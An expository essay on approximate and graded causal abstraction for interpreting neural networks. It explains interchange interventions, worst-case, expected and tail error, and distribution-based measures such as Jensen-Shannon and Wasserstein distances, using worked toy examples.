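# Approximate and graded causal abstraction: measuring how far a simple algorithm explains a neural network

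## Exact causal abstraction and how a network falls short of it

Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed and a simple causal model of the same system. It holds when the simple model correctly describes, in coarser terms, how the detailed one behaves, including how it behaves after someone changes one of its parts. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2019) gives the examples of human behaviour, which can be described through firing neurons or through beliefs and desires, and elections, which can be described voter by voter or bloc by bloc.

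In AI research the detailed system is usually a neural network. Anyone with a network's weights can read every number it computes, but reading those numbers doesn't show why the network gave the answer it gave. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover human-readable algorithms from trained networks, therefore propose a simpler causal model and test whether it is true of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) argues that causal abstraction supplies the theory for this work. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) points out that this setting has an advantage over climate science or neuroscience, because researchers know the network completely, whereas a low-level model of the weather only approximates a truth that nobody has access to. Researchers can stop the network partway through a run, overwrite any number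 and let it continue.

Exact causal abstraction allows no error. Trained networks seldom satisfy it, so researchers have devised approximate and graded versions that quantify how far a network departs from it. The rest of this section describes the exact relation.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model consists of variables, the possible values of each, and rules that determine the value of one variable from the values of others. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) divides the variables into exogenous ones, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous ones, whose values the rules determine. A context is one setting of all the exogenous variables. If no variable depends on itself through a chain of others, a context determines the value of every endogenous variable, and one can compute these values by applying the rules in order.

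An intervention sets one or more endogenous variables to chosen values and suspends their rules. All other rules stay the same, so the effects of the change run forward through the model.

Geiger and colleagues give a small algorithm as an example. Its input is four shapes in two pairs, and its output is true if both pairs match or neither does. The intermediate variable Y1 is true if the first pair matches, Y2 is true if the second pair matches, and the output Z is true if Y1 and Y2 agree. On the input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, Y1 is true, Y2 is false and Z is false. An intervention that sets Y2 to true makes Z true. The third and fourth shapes still differ, but Y2 no longer depends on them.

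A neural network fits the same definition. Its neurons are the variables, and the rule for each neuron is the usual arithmetic: a weighted sum of earlier neurons, then a fixed activation function. The input plays the part of the context, and overwriting an activation in the middle of a run is an intervention. Geiger and colleagues wrote out a network of this kind for the shapes task, with weights they chose by hand. It has two input neurons per shape and two output neurons, one for true and one for false, and its answer is whichever output neuron has the larger value. (They treat the input neurons as ordinary variables that the experimenter sets, where Beckers and colleagues would speak of a context. The difference is one of bookkeeping.)

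### The alignment and the exact condition

Comparing two models with different variables requires a translation between them, called an alignment. An alignment assigns a group of low-level variables to each high-level variable and maps the group's values to values of that variable. In the hand-built network, the first four neurons of the first hidden layer correspond to Y1, the next four to Y2, and the two output neurons to Z, which is true when the "true" neuron has the larger value. Hidden neurons outside these groups correspond to nothing in the algorithm and are left out of the comparison.

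Taken together, the maps turn any complete state of the low-level model into a complete state of the high-level model. Call this combined translation τ. Two further maps complete the apparatus: δ translates low-level contexts into high-level ones, and ω translates low-level interventions into high-level ones. Write L(u, i) for the state in which the low-level model ends up in context u under intervention i, and H for the same function of the high-level model. The high-level model is an exact abstraction of the low-level model if

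τ(L(u, i)) = H(δ(u), ω(i))

for every context u and every allowed intervention i.

On the left, we intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result. On the right, we translate the input and the intervention first, then run the algorithm. The two results must be equal. Lorenz and Tull, who unify several competing definitions in one mathematical framework, call this equality the fundamental rule of abstraction.

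The definition covers only "allowed" interventions because many low-level interventions have no high-level counterpart. Beckers and Halpern describe an election with 99 voters, whom a coarser model sorts into three groups of 33 and represents by three vote totals. Forcing voter number 3 to vote yes doesn't fix any group's total; it only rules out a total of zero for the first group. Roughly, a low-level intervention translates into a high-level one if the low-level states compatible with the first map to exactly the set of high-level states compatible with the second. If no high-level intervention meets this test, ω is undefined there and the condition does not apply. Some high-level interventions are also ruled out. Beckers and colleagues doubt that, under the ideal gas law, it is meaningful to change the temperature while holding pressure and volume constant.

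The strength of an exact abstraction claim therefore depends on which interventions are allowed. Beckers and Halpern show this with an extreme case that meets the definition Rubenstein and colleagues proposed in 2017. Suppose two unrelated models allow only the empty intervention, which changes nothing, and each has all its probability on a single context. If τ maps every state of one model to the one state that the other reaches, each model qualifies as an exact transformation of the other. Beckers and Halpern rule this out by requiring agreement in every context and by deriving ω from τ, so that nobody can choose ω for convenience. Their notion of strong abstraction also requires the allowed interventions to cover every possible intervention on the high-level model.

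### Constructive abstraction

The definition so far allows τ to compute each high-level variable from all the low-level variables together. Constructive abstraction instead divides the low-level variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable and possibly a remainder that τ ignores, and requires the value of each high-level variable to depend only on its own group. The maps for the individual variables then determine τ completely, as *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) makes explicit. Beckers and Halpern expect this special case to be the most useful in practice, and the shapes network is an instance of it. The climate model that Beckers and colleagues use as their running example is nearly one too. In that model, a grid of wind speeds over the equatorial Pacific becomes one variable and a grid of sea surface temperatures becomes another, one of whose values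 corresponds to El Niño.

Geiger and colleagues break every such alignment into three operations: dropping variables, merging a group of variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. Merging variables loses nothing, because the new variable keeps every combination of the old values. Dropping variables and merging values discard detail, and merging values is harmless only if the merged values lead to the same outcomes. Beckers and Halpern give the example of replacing three variables with their sum. If two settings of the variables have the same sum but lead to different outcomes, the sum cannot stand in for the three.

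In trained networks the groups need not consist of whole neurons. Geiger and colleagues construct a model that computes "X1 and X2" through two intermediate variables. The model rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, so each variable holds a mixture of X1 and X2, and no grouping of the variables separates the two inputs. Reversing the rotation gives each input its own variable. An internal site, the part of the network that an alignment picks out, may therefore be a set of directions in a layer as well as a set of neurons.

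### Interchange interventions

Testing an alignment requires setting neurons in the network to particular values, but the definitions don't specify which values to use. Most settings of a group of neurons never occur on any input, and it is unclear what they should mean in the algorithm. Interchange interventions avoid this problem by using values from the network's own runs. The experimenter picks two inputs, the base and the source, runs the network on the source, and records the values at the chosen site. The experimenter then runs the network on the base, replacing the values at that site with the recorded ones. Finally, the experimenter does the same in the algorithm, using the high-level variable that the alignment assigns to the site, and compares the algorithm's output with the network's.

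In the shapes example, suppose the base is triangle, triangle, triangle, square and the source is square, triangle, triangle, triangle. The second pair matches in the source, so Y2 is true there. The first pair matches in the base, so putting the source's value of Y2 into the base changes the algorithm's output from false to true. Copying the values of the four neurons that correspond to Y2 from the source run into the base run has the same effect in the hand-built network. Geiger and colleagues provide code that checks every case: 81 possible inputs, 81² = 6,561 pairs of base and source for swaps of a single intermediate variable, and 81³ = 531,441 triples for swaps of both variables from two different sources. The exact condition holds in all of them, as the weights were chosen to ensure.

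Interchange interventions also supply a translation from the network's internal values to the algorithm's. The value at a site on a given input translates into the value that the corresponding high-level variable takes on that input. Geiger and colleagues note that this translation is contradictory if two inputs produce the same value at the site but different values of the variable, and the abstraction then fails for that alignment.

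Interchange interventions can set a variable only to values that some input produces, so Lorenz and Tull class them as weaker than interventions that can set it to any value.

### A network with three facts

The following example goes wrong in just the way that Geiger and colleagues describe, and it is small enough to work out in full. Three independent facts, o1, o2 and o3, are each true half the time. A network receives them and outputs

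(o1 and o2) or o3.

Inside the network, one site S carries only o3. Another part computes "o1 and o2", and the output is true if either value is true. A researcher who does not know this proposes a high-level model with a single intermediate variable A, equal to (o1 and o2) or o3, and an output that copies A. The researcher assigns S to A, wrongly assuming that S carries the whole answer.

The example idealises a toy task from *Bucketing the Good Apples*, where Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) found a site of roughly this kind in a small language model.

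Running the network without interventions cannot expose the mistake, because the network and the hypothesised algorithm both give the correct output on all eight possible inputs. The difference appears under a swap. Let o1 and o2 be true and o3 false in the base, so the right answer is true, and let all three be false in the source, so the right answer is false.

In the network, S holds "false" on the source because o3 is false there. Writing that value into the base run changes nothing, since o3 is also false in the base and S already holds "false". The other part still detects that o1 and o2 are true, so the network outputs true. In the high-level model, A is false on the source, and the output copies A. Writing that value into the base therefore makes the high-level output false, which doesn't match the network's output.

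No map from S to A can fix this failure, because the base and source inputs produce the same value at S while A is true for one and false for the other. If the researcher had proposed that S carries only o3, with "o1 and o2" computed elsewhere, every swap at S would have succeeded.

With eight possible bases and eight possible sources, there are 64 swaps, all equally likely. Whether a swap succeeds depends on o3 in the source and on whether "o1 and o2" is true in each of the two inputs.

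| o3 in the source | "o1 and o2" in the base | "o1 and o2" in the source | Network's output | Output under the hypothesis | Number of swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | either | either | true | true | 32 |
| false | false | false | false | false | 18 |
| false | true | true | true | true | 2 |
| false | true | false | true | false | 6 |
| false | false | true | false | true | 6 |

The 12 failures are in the bottom two rows, and the swap worked through above is one of the six in the second-to-last row. The other 52 of the 64 swaps succeed, or about 81 percent. Researchers call this percentage the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of the hypothesis.

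Trained networks also produce mixed results like these. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, until it added three numbers perfectly. They then tested whether each layer held single addends, sums of two, or the complete sum. Early layers kept the three numbers separate, and the last layer held only the total. In many of the layers between, every hypothesis with an intermediate step held for some swaps and failed for others. Only the hypothesis that the site carries the complete sum scored perfectly at every layer, and it doesn't explain the order of the additions.

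The exact condition covers every context and every allowed intervention, so a single counterexample refutes a hypothesis. Pîslar and colleagues consider this too rigid for practical use, but they also find a partial score hard to interpret, because an explanation that holds for 70 percent of swaps may be mostly right or thoroughly misleading. In the three-fact network, the researcher's hypothesis passes 52 of 64 swaps, but the failed swap with o1 and o2 true in the base is enough to make it false. A hypothesis that failed all 64 swaps would get the same exact verdict.

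## Distances between outcomes: worst-case, expected and tail error

Beckers and colleagues replaced this yes-or-no verdict with a number. They count two models as close when their predictions about the same interventions are close, because people use causal models to predict what an intervention will do. This means measuring the distance between the two sides of the exact condition, τ(L(u, i)) and H(δ(u), ω(i)), instead of requiring them to be equal. To combine the distances for all contexts and interventions into a single number, they consider the largest distance, the expected distance and the probability of a large distance.

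### Distance between two states

Beckers and colleagues measure the distance between two complete states of a model with a metric, a function d that is zero when the states are the same and positive when they differ. A metric must also be symmetric, and the distance between two states must never exceed the sum of their distances to any third state.

They leave the choice of metric to the user, because people want different things from the same model. In their example a model has five variables, of which X3 is gender and X4 is height, and the distance between two states x and x′ is

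√(w1(x1 − x1′)² + … + w5(x5 − x5′)²)

where each weight w expresses how much the researcher cares about that variable. One researcher has no interest in gender and sets w3 to 0. Another cares about gender but not height, and sets w3 to 1 and w4 to 0. If a model gets everything right except that it predicts heights 10 centimetres too large, the second researcher will call it perfect and the first will not. Units matter as well. With a weight of 1, the same mistake adds 100 under the root if the variable records centimetres and 0.01 if it records metres. An abstraction error of 0.5 therefore means nothing until one knows the metric behind it.

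If gender has a weight of zero, two states that differ only in gender are at distance zero, so the function is no longer a metric, a consequence Beckers and colleagues don't discuss. An error of zero then shows agreement only on the variables with positive weight. Many tests of neural networks, including interchange intervention accuracy, compare only the final outputs and so in effect give every intermediate variable a weight of zero. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* that even perfect interchange intervention accuracy does not certify an abstraction in the general sense, since the intermediate variables may still disagree.

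### The worst case

The simplest comparison is between two models that have the same variables and differ only in their rules. For each context u and each allowed intervention i, both models end up in some state, and d gives the distance between the two states. The distance between the models is the largest of these:

d_max(M1, M2) = max over i and u of d(M1(u, i), M2(u, i))

If d_max is at most α, then M1's predictions are within α of M2's in every context and under every allowed intervention.

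For a low-level and a high-level model, the comparison passes through the translation, and Beckers and colleagues define the worst-case abstraction error as

d_τ(L, H) = min over δ, max over i and u, of d(τ(L(u, i)), H(δ(u), ω(i)))

and call H a τ-α approximate abstraction of L if this error is at most α. In their climate example, the error is the gap between the two resulting values of the high-level temperature variable, for the wind pattern and context where that gap is widest.

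The metric compares high-level states, so detail that τ discards never counts as error. A high-level model with only one state has zero error, because τ maps every low-level state to that state. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) uses such a model to show that an agent who only minimizes error may choose an abstraction that carries no information.

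Beckers and colleagues take the minimum over δ because they regard the translation of contexts as a minor matter. The same δ must be used for all interventions, but the freedom to choose it can still hide a disagreement. Suppose the context is a coin toss, and a light is on after heads in one model and after tails in the other. The models disagree on every toss, so d_max is as large as it can be. But a δ that swaps heads and tails makes them agree perfectly, so the abstraction error is zero. Beckers and colleagues state that the two measures are equal when τ leaves every state unchanged, but this example shows that δ must also leave the contexts unchanged. With a neural network, the context is an input that the experimenter can read, so it makes sense to fix δ in advance.

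The error is zero exactly when the abstraction is exact. If the error is zero, the largest distance under some δ is zero. Distances are never negative, so all the others are zero too. A metric is zero only between identical states, so this δ satisfies the exact condition in every context and under every allowed intervention. Conversely, if some δ satisfies the exact condition, every distance under it is zero.

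Beckers and colleagues assume finite models, so a largest distance always exists, and any two models whose variables and interventions fit together are approximate abstractions for some α. Saying that one model approximately abstracts another is therefore informative only with a statement of how large α is.

When outcomes can only be right or wrong, the worst-case error gives no more information than the exact verdict. If a wrong output counts as a distance of 1, every hypothesis about the three-fact network that fails even one swap has a worst-case error of 1.

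### Expected error and tail error

Beckers and colleagues therefore add a probability Pr for each context. For two models with the same variables, the expected error is

max over i of Σ_u Pr(u) · d(M1(u, i), M2(u, i))

The expected error replaces the worst-case rule's maximum over contexts with an average and keeps the maximum over interventions. For an abstraction, we insert τ, δ and ω as before and minimise over δ, but now the low-level contexts that δ translates into a given high-level context must have the same total probability as that context.

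An average treats many small errors like a few large ones. Someone who can live with small errors may prefer to know how likely a serious one is, and for that purpose Beckers and colleagues define a tail error with a threshold β:

max over i of Pr(the contexts u in which d(M1(u, i), M2(u, i)) ≥ β)

Here α is a probability rather than a distance. Under this rule, two models can be within α = 0.01 of each other and still disagree greatly in one context out of a hundred. Beckers and colleagues write out the tail rule only for models with the same variables and say that the version for abstractions is analogous.

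The expected error limits the tail error. If the mean distance is m, the probability of a distance of β or more can't exceed m/β, since otherwise those contexts alone would push the mean above m. The mean doesn't limit the worst case in this way, because the worst case may occur in a context so improbable that it hardly affects the mean.

### An example under all three rules

Let the low-level model take two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and report the last digit of their sum. The high-level model sees only the last digit of each number. It adds the two digits and keeps the carry, so its total can be anything from 0 to 18. For 47 and 38 the low-level model reports 5, because the sum is 85, while the high-level model computes 7 + 8 = 15. The translation τ reduces each input to its last digit and leaves the reported number as it is. (Formally the low-level output may also range up to 18, because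 τ has to reach every high-level state. Its rule just never produces more than 9.)

The distance between two high-level states is the sum of the absolute differences in the two digits and in the result. The context sets the input numbers, all pairs are equally likely, and for now the only allowed intervention is the empty one. The best δ gives the high-level model the last digits of the actual inputs, because any other choice adds at least as much error in the digits as it could remove from the result.

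The two models agree when the last digits add up to 9 or less and differ by 10 otherwise. Of the 100 possible pairs, 45 add up to 10 or more. So the worst-case error is 10, the expected error is 0.45 × 10 = 4.5, and the probability of an error of 10 is 0.45.

For comparison, a second high-level model always gets the last digit right and then adds 5 to it.

| Rule | Model that keeps the carry | Model that always adds 5 |
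|---|---|---|
| Worst-case error | 10 | 5 |
| Expected error | 4.5 | 5 |
| Probability of an error of at least 5 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Probability of an error of at least 10 | 0.45 | 0 |

The worst-case error is lower for the model that always adds 5, while the expected error is slightly lower for the model that keeps the carry. Which model has the lower tail error depends on β. A user who needs the exact digit would surely choose the model that keeps the carry, since it is right 55 percent of the time and the other is never right. Someone who only needs to be within 5 would choose the model that always adds 5.

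The expected error also depends on which inputs are common. The first model's expected error is 0 if all the numbers end in a digit from 0 to 4, because no pair produces a carry, and 10 if they all end in 5 to 9, because every pair does. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2025) address this dependence in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* by taking the largest expected error over a set of context distributions near the observed one.

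Allowing interventions can raise the expected error, because the rule takes the maximum over them. Suppose the researcher may set the first number and the second is random. Setting the first to 9 produces a carry unless the second ends in 0, which happens one time in ten, so the expected error rises from 4.5 to 9. If the researcher may set both numbers, setting both to 9 always produces a carry. The expected error is then 10, the same as the worst case, because neither number is random.

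Geiger and colleagues also get 4.5 in their version of this example. They treat each choice of the two numbers as an intervention and average over all such interventions. The 2019 rule would instead take the maximum, which is 10. They describe the high-level model as summing only multiples of 10, but the maps they write down keep the last digits, and those maps give 4.5. They also draw the inputs uniformly from all the whole numbers, but no such distribution exists, so the numbers above stop at 99.

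### The intervention distribution

So far every low-level intervention has counted equally, however bizarre. Beckers and colleagues object that the point of an abstraction is often to leave out rare low-level cases. Their example is setting a room to 70°F. Countless arrangements of air molecules have the right mean energy, including one in which a corner of the room is superheated and the rest is frozen. Someone who turns up a thermostat doesn't intend that arrangement. They usually can't observe which arrangement results, but they may know a good deal about which are likely, for instance because they know the heater has a fan that circulates the air.

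An intervention distribution records this knowledge by giving, for each high-level intervention, the probability that each low-level intervention is the one that carries it out. This probability must be positive for every low-level intervention that ω translates into the high-level one, and zero for all others. The probability of the frozen room can therefore be arbitrarily small, but not zero.

In this invented example, the high-level model predicts that a desk in the room will be at the temperature on the thermostat, and the distance is the prediction's error in degrees.

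| How the room reaches a mean of 70°F | Probability | Temperature at the desk | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fan mixes the air | 0.95 | 69°F | 1 |
| The air mixes poorly | 0.049 | 62°F | 8 |
| One corner is superheated and the rest frozen | 0.001 | 20°F | 50 |

The worst low-level intervention gives an error of 50 degrees. The expected error is 0.95 × 1 + 0.049 × 8 + 0.001 × 50, or about 1.4 degrees, which fairly describes what the thermostat's owner will experience.

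With an intervention distribution, the abstraction error is the expected distance over contexts and low-level interventions, maximized over high-level interventions. Suppose the heater mixes the air badly at high settings, and the expected error is largest at 90°F, where it is 6 degrees (again an invented number). The score for the whole model is then 6, even if nobody ever sets the room to 90°F. The intervention distribution covers pairs of a low-level and a high-level intervention, so it also gives the frequency of each high-level one, but the formula doesn't use those frequencies. Méloux and colleagues do use them. They draw a high-level intervention at random, then a low-level one that matches it, then a context, and average the distance over all three.

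Beckers and colleagues say little about how to choose the probabilities when the mechanism is unknown. A later paper, *Formalizing and falsifying causal pathways of rare events* (2026), takes them from the system's ordinary behaviour. Its high-level variables record whether a quantity has exceeded an unusually high threshold. Following a definition by Zhu and colleagues, it replaces "set this variable to true" with a random draw from the values the quantity takes when it exceeds the threshold. This is convenient because the distribution can be estimated from data, but a value may arise differently by itself than when somebody brings it about. For example, rooms that reach 90°F on a summer afternoon are warm throughout, so they are a poor guide to a room with a heater running at full power in one corner.

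The 2019 paper also contains a slip that could mislead someone implementing the measure. The caption to the figure on this case describes the error as the distance between two expectations, but the formal definition takes the expectation of the distance. Suppose the desk is at 60°F half the time and 80°F the other half, and the high-level model predicts 70°F. The expectations are equal, so the caption's measure gives 0. The formal definition gives 10, because the prediction is off by 10°F each time.

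### Why not count wrong arrows?

The more common way to compare two causal models is to compare their graphs, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables that depend directly on it. The structural Hamming distance counts the pairs of variables whose connection differs between the two graphs, with an arrow missing, extra or reversed.

This count can include harmless mistakes. *Evaluating Causal Models by Comparing Interventional Distributions* (2016) gives an example in which an estimated graph differs from the true one in a single edge, but the estimates for all interventions are correct. To compare the effects themselves, Peters and Bühlmann introduced another count in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* (2013). Beckers and colleagues paraphrase this distance as the number of pairs (X, Y) for which some setting of X leads to a different distribution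 of Y in the two models.

They share the motive but object that the count ignores the size of the errors. If the inputs in the addition example are single digits, both models have the same variables, and both graphs have an arrow from each input to the result. The Hamming distance is therefore 0, although the models' outputs differ by 10 on almost half the inputs. The intervention distance is 2, because setting either input gives a different distribution of results in the two models. If the high-level model instead output the correct digit plus 0.001, the distances would still be 0 and 2, but the worst-case error would fall from 10 to 0.001.

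The intervention distance also covers only interventions on one variable at a time. Suppose X1 and X2 are both false unless an intervention changes them. In one model Y is true only when both are true, and in the other Y is always false. Setting X1 alone or X2 alone leaves Y false in both models, so the intervention distance is 0. Setting both to true makes Y true in the first model only, so the worst-case distance is above 0 as long as the allowed interventions include setting both. Neither count can measure how well one model abstracts another, because both counts need two models with the same variables, and an abstraction relates models whose variables differ.

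### Outcomes matched case by case

The 2019 distances all compare the two models context by context, then take a maximum, an average or a tail probability. But Beckers and colleagues define exact abstraction for probabilistic models by requiring only that, for every allowed intervention, the distribution of translated low-level states equals the distribution of high-level states. An expected error of zero guarantees this, but the condition can also hold when the expected error is not zero, so the two are not equivalent as they state.

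Adding a switch to the coin-and-light example shows why. In the low-level model, the light is on after heads, wherever the switch is. In the high-level model, the light is on after heads if the switch is down and after tails if it is up. Wherever someone sets the switch, the light is on half the time in both models, so all the distributions match and the abstraction is exact by the definition for probabilistic models. But if δ matches heads with heads, the models disagree on every toss when the switch is up, and if δ swaps heads and tails, they disagree on every toss when it is down. If a wrong light counts as 1, the expected error at the worse switch position is 1 whichever δ one picks. For any given toss, flipping the switch makes no difference to the light in the low-level model but always changes it in the high-level one.

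Méloux and colleagues call a match in each single case counterfactual and a match between distributions interventional. The stricter, counterfactual comparison is possible for a neural network that runs without randomness, because the experimenter knows which input produced each output and can feed the same input to the algorithm. Their benchmark also contains a simulated gas with its own randomness, and they had no way to pair each random run of the simulator with an outcome of the gas law. They could therefore compare only distributions, which requires replacing the metric on states with a divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

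## Distances between probability distributions

Méloux and colleagues compared distributions because they had no way to pair the outcomes. Researchers who learn abstractions from data usually can't pair them either, because they can observe how often each outcome follows an intervention, but rarely what the same case would have done under a different one. Comparing distributions also doesn't require a metric on outcomes, and some researchers prefer it for that reason. But it is a weaker test, because the error can be zero even when the two models disagree in some contexts.

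### Equal distributions, different outcomes

In the coin-and-switch models, the low-level light always follows the coin, while the high-level light does the opposite when the switch is up. Every distribution matches, yet the expected error is 1. This refutes one direction of the proposition by Beckers and colleagues that a probabilistic abstraction has zero error if and only if it is exact. The other direction holds because, if the expected error is zero, the outcomes agree in every context with positive probability. Since δ also carries the low-level probabilities over to the high-level contexts, the distributions agree too. The conference proceedings version has the same proposition and definitions. Both versions call the proposition straightforward, and neither proves it.

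The problem comes from δ, which must pair the contexts the same way for every intervention. If the pairing could depend on the switch position, one could match heads with heads when the switch is down and heads with tails when it is up, and the error would vanish. The 1-Wasserstein distance allows this. It is the smallest average distance one can achieve by pairing the outcomes of one distribution with the outcomes of the other, and the best pairing can differ between interventions. Replacing the expected distance with the Wasserstein distance makes the proposition true, because the Wasserstein distance is zero exactly when the two distributions are equal. The Wasserstein distance also never exceeds the expected error, because every permitted δ is one of the pairings it minimizes over. Alternatively, one can keep the expected error and call a probabilistic abstraction exact only if the outcomes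 agree in each context.

Whether the weaker comparison is enough depends on the use. In *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas imagine a laboratory that uses a detailed model of lung cancer to estimate a health index and sends some patients for further examination. A second laboratory wants to do the same with a simpler model. If the two models agree in distribution, both laboratories send the same proportion of patients. But they may send different patients, so someone who needs the examination could miss it.

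For a neural network, the distance between distributions depends on whether the input counts as context or as a variable that the experimenter sets. This choice made no difference when we compared outcomes case by case. Suppose a network answers "yes" to exactly half of its inputs and "no" to the rest, and a hypothesis predicts the opposite answer every time. If the input is context, both distributions are half "yes" and half "no", so the hypothesis matches perfectly. If the experimenter sets the input, each distribution contains a single answer, and the hypothesis is wrong on every input.

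The match between the coin models also depends on the coin being fair. If it lands heads 90 percent of the time, the low-level light is on 90 percent of the time whether the switch is up or down. No coin can produce this in the high-level model, because a coin that gives 90 percent with the switch down gives 10 percent with it up. To stop a well-chosen distribution from hiding such differences, Beckers and Halpern introduced a stricter notion, the uniform transformation. It requires that for every distribution over low-level contexts there is some distribution over high-level contexts under which the models agree.

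### The Jensen-Shannon error

Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, raise two objections to measuring error with a metric on outcomes. First, comparing candidate abstractions requires a metric on the high-level variables of each, so researchers have to decide how important their newly invented variables are. Second, choosing a metric takes detailed knowledge of the system and of what the model is for. They argue that a researcher who knows what the model is for can test it directly by looking at the actions it recommends, and then it need not resemble a more detailed model at all. A researcher who doesn't know needs a measure that favours models useful for many tasks.

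This argument leaves out a common middle case, in which people know that an error of 1 degree is harmless and an error of 50 degrees is not, but have no particular decision to test.

Rischel and Weichwald's own measure rests on a guessing problem. A fair coin decides whether an observer sees an outcome of the low-level model, translated by τ, or an outcome of the high-level model. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average amount of information, in bits, that the outcome gives about the coin. For two distributions p and q with the midpoint m = (p + q)/2, it equals

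JSD(p, q) = h(m) − ½h(p) − ½h(q)

where h(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) is the entropy of p. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are equal and 1 if they have no outcome in common. Its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, obeys the triangle inequality, so the errors of successive abstractions add up to no more than their sum. The error of a whole abstraction is

max over S and x of √JSD(H_x, τ(L_x))

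Here S is any set of high-level variables, including the empty set, and x is a setting of them. H_x is the distribution of high-level states after setting S to x, and L_x is the distribution of low-level states after carrying out that intervention in the low-level model. There may be many ways to carry it out, so the modeller supplies an intervention kernel, which gives a probability for each. The kernel plays the same role as the intervention distribution of Beckers and colleagues.

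Rischel and Weichwald mention models that replace two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL, with total cholesterol. Suppose, with invented numbers, that diets A and B raise total cholesterol to the same level, A mostly through LDL and B mostly through HDL. Heart disease develops in 90 percent of people on diet A and 60 percent of people on diet B. The high-level model includes only total cholesterol, so it predicts 75 percent for both diets.

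If doctors prescribe only diet A, the distributions to compare are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.75, 0.25), and their midpoint is (0.825, 0.175). The entropies of the three are 0.469, 0.811 and 0.669. The divergence is 0.669 minus the average of 0.469 and 0.811, which is 0.029, and the distance is its square root, 0.17. For diet B alone, the same calculation gives a distance of 0.14.

If doctors prescribe each diet half the time, heart disease follows in 75 percent of cases and the error for this intervention is 0. Rischel and Weichwald expect a large error when the low-level versions of an intervention have very different effects, but their formula doesn't guarantee one, because it measures the distance after the kernel has mixed the outcomes of the two diets. Measuring the distance for each diet first and then averaging gives 0.15. The formal definition of Beckers and colleagues also measures before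 averaging, but with its own metric.

The Jensen-Shannon distance also ignores how far apart two outcomes are. In the thermostat example, the desk was at 69°F, 62°F or 20°F and the high-level model predicted 70°F. With temperatures in whole degrees, the two distributions share no outcomes, so the distance is 1, its maximum. It would still be 1 if the desk were always at 20°F. The Wasserstein distance in the original example is 1.4 degrees, the same as the expected error, because each desk temperature can be paired only with 70°F.

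Recording temperatures in ten-degree bands instead, with one band running from 65 to 74, puts 95 percent of the low-level outcomes in the predicted band and lowers the Jensen-Shannon distance to 0.16. Rischel and Weichwald's models have finitely many outcomes, so applying them to a continuous quantity requires choosing such bands, and that choice determines which errors count, much as a metric would. Rischel and Weichwald acknowledge that a similar theory could be built on the Wasserstein distance, provided that the maps between models never increase distances.

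If a system is deterministic and the interventions fix all its inputs, each distribution puts all its probability on one outcome. Each Jensen-Shannon distance is then 0 or 1, so the maximum again gives only a yes-or-no answer.

The guessing problem also works with the real system in place of a low-level model. One player flips a coin to decide whether to carry out an intervention in reality or sample its outcome from the model. The other player sees the intervention and the outcome, states a probability p that the outcome is real, and scores 1 + log₂ p if it is and 1 + log₂(1 − p) if it is not. (The paper prints a minus sign before the logarithms, which would reward wrong guesses.) The highest achievable average score equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence. In principle, then, experiments can estimate how far a model is from reality without a detailed model to compare it with.

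### Consistency and information loss

Zennaro and his co-authors start from a diagram with a low and a high level. On each level, an arrow represents running that level's model to get from interventions to outcomes. Upward arrows translate low-level values into high-level ones, and downward arrows spread probability evenly over all the low-level values that translate into a given high-level value. Zennaro and his co-authors acknowledge that an even spread may be physically meaningless, and note that Rischel and Weichwald's kernel avoids this.

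Each of the four measures takes two paths through the diagram with the same start and end points and computes the Jensen-Shannon distance between the distributions they produce.

| Measure | One route | The other route |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional consistency | Run the low-level model, then translate the outcome up | Translate the intervention up, then run the high-level model |
| Interventional information loss | Run the low-level model | Translate the intervention up, run the high-level model, then spread the outcome over low-level values |
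| Interventional superresolution information loss | Run the high-level model | Spread the intervention over low-level values, run the low-level model, then translate the outcome up |
| Interventional superresolution consistency | Run the high-level model, then spread the outcome over low-level values | Spread the intervention over low-level values, then run the low-level model |

Rischel and Weichwald's error uses the same routes as superresolution information loss but replaces the even spread with their kernel. Interventional consistency starts from each low-level intervention separately, so mixing interventions can't hide a difference between two diets.

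The score for the whole abstraction is the largest distance over a set of tests, where each test specifies which high-level variables to set and which to observe. Unlike Rischel and Weichwald's paper, the 2023 paper leaves out the empty intervention. The models of two laboratories can therefore have an error of zero even if their patients smoke at different rates, provided smoking has the same effect in both models.

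As with the worst-case error, a model with a single value has an interventional consistency error of 0. In one of the paper's examples, a laboratory abstracts a model of smoking and lung cancer to a smaller model that relates smoking to a health index, with an error of about 0.385. The one-value model would therefore score better. More generally, abstracting a model further may lower the error, so a lower error is not evidence that a model captures more.

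The cholesterol example shows how information loss changes the ranking. One model merges the diets and predicts a 75 percent risk for them. The other merges the diets and also merges "ill" and "well" into a single outcome. The table gives the distances for setting the diet and observing the illness.

| Measure | Model that predicts 75 percent | Model with one value |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional consistency | 0.17 | 0 |
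| Interventional information loss | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Interventional superresolution information loss | 0 | 0 |
| Interventional superresolution consistency | 0 | 0.22 |

The model with one value does well on consistency because it makes no prediction that could fail. Information loss, however, depends on the model's low-level predictions. Spreading its single outcome evenly over the low-level outcomes gives a 50 percent risk of illness, far from the 90 percent under diet A. The paper lists only interventional consistency as giving one-value models a score of zero, but superresolution information loss does too. Both measures compare distributions over high-level outcomes, and the paper proves that superresolution information loss never exceeds interventional consistency error.

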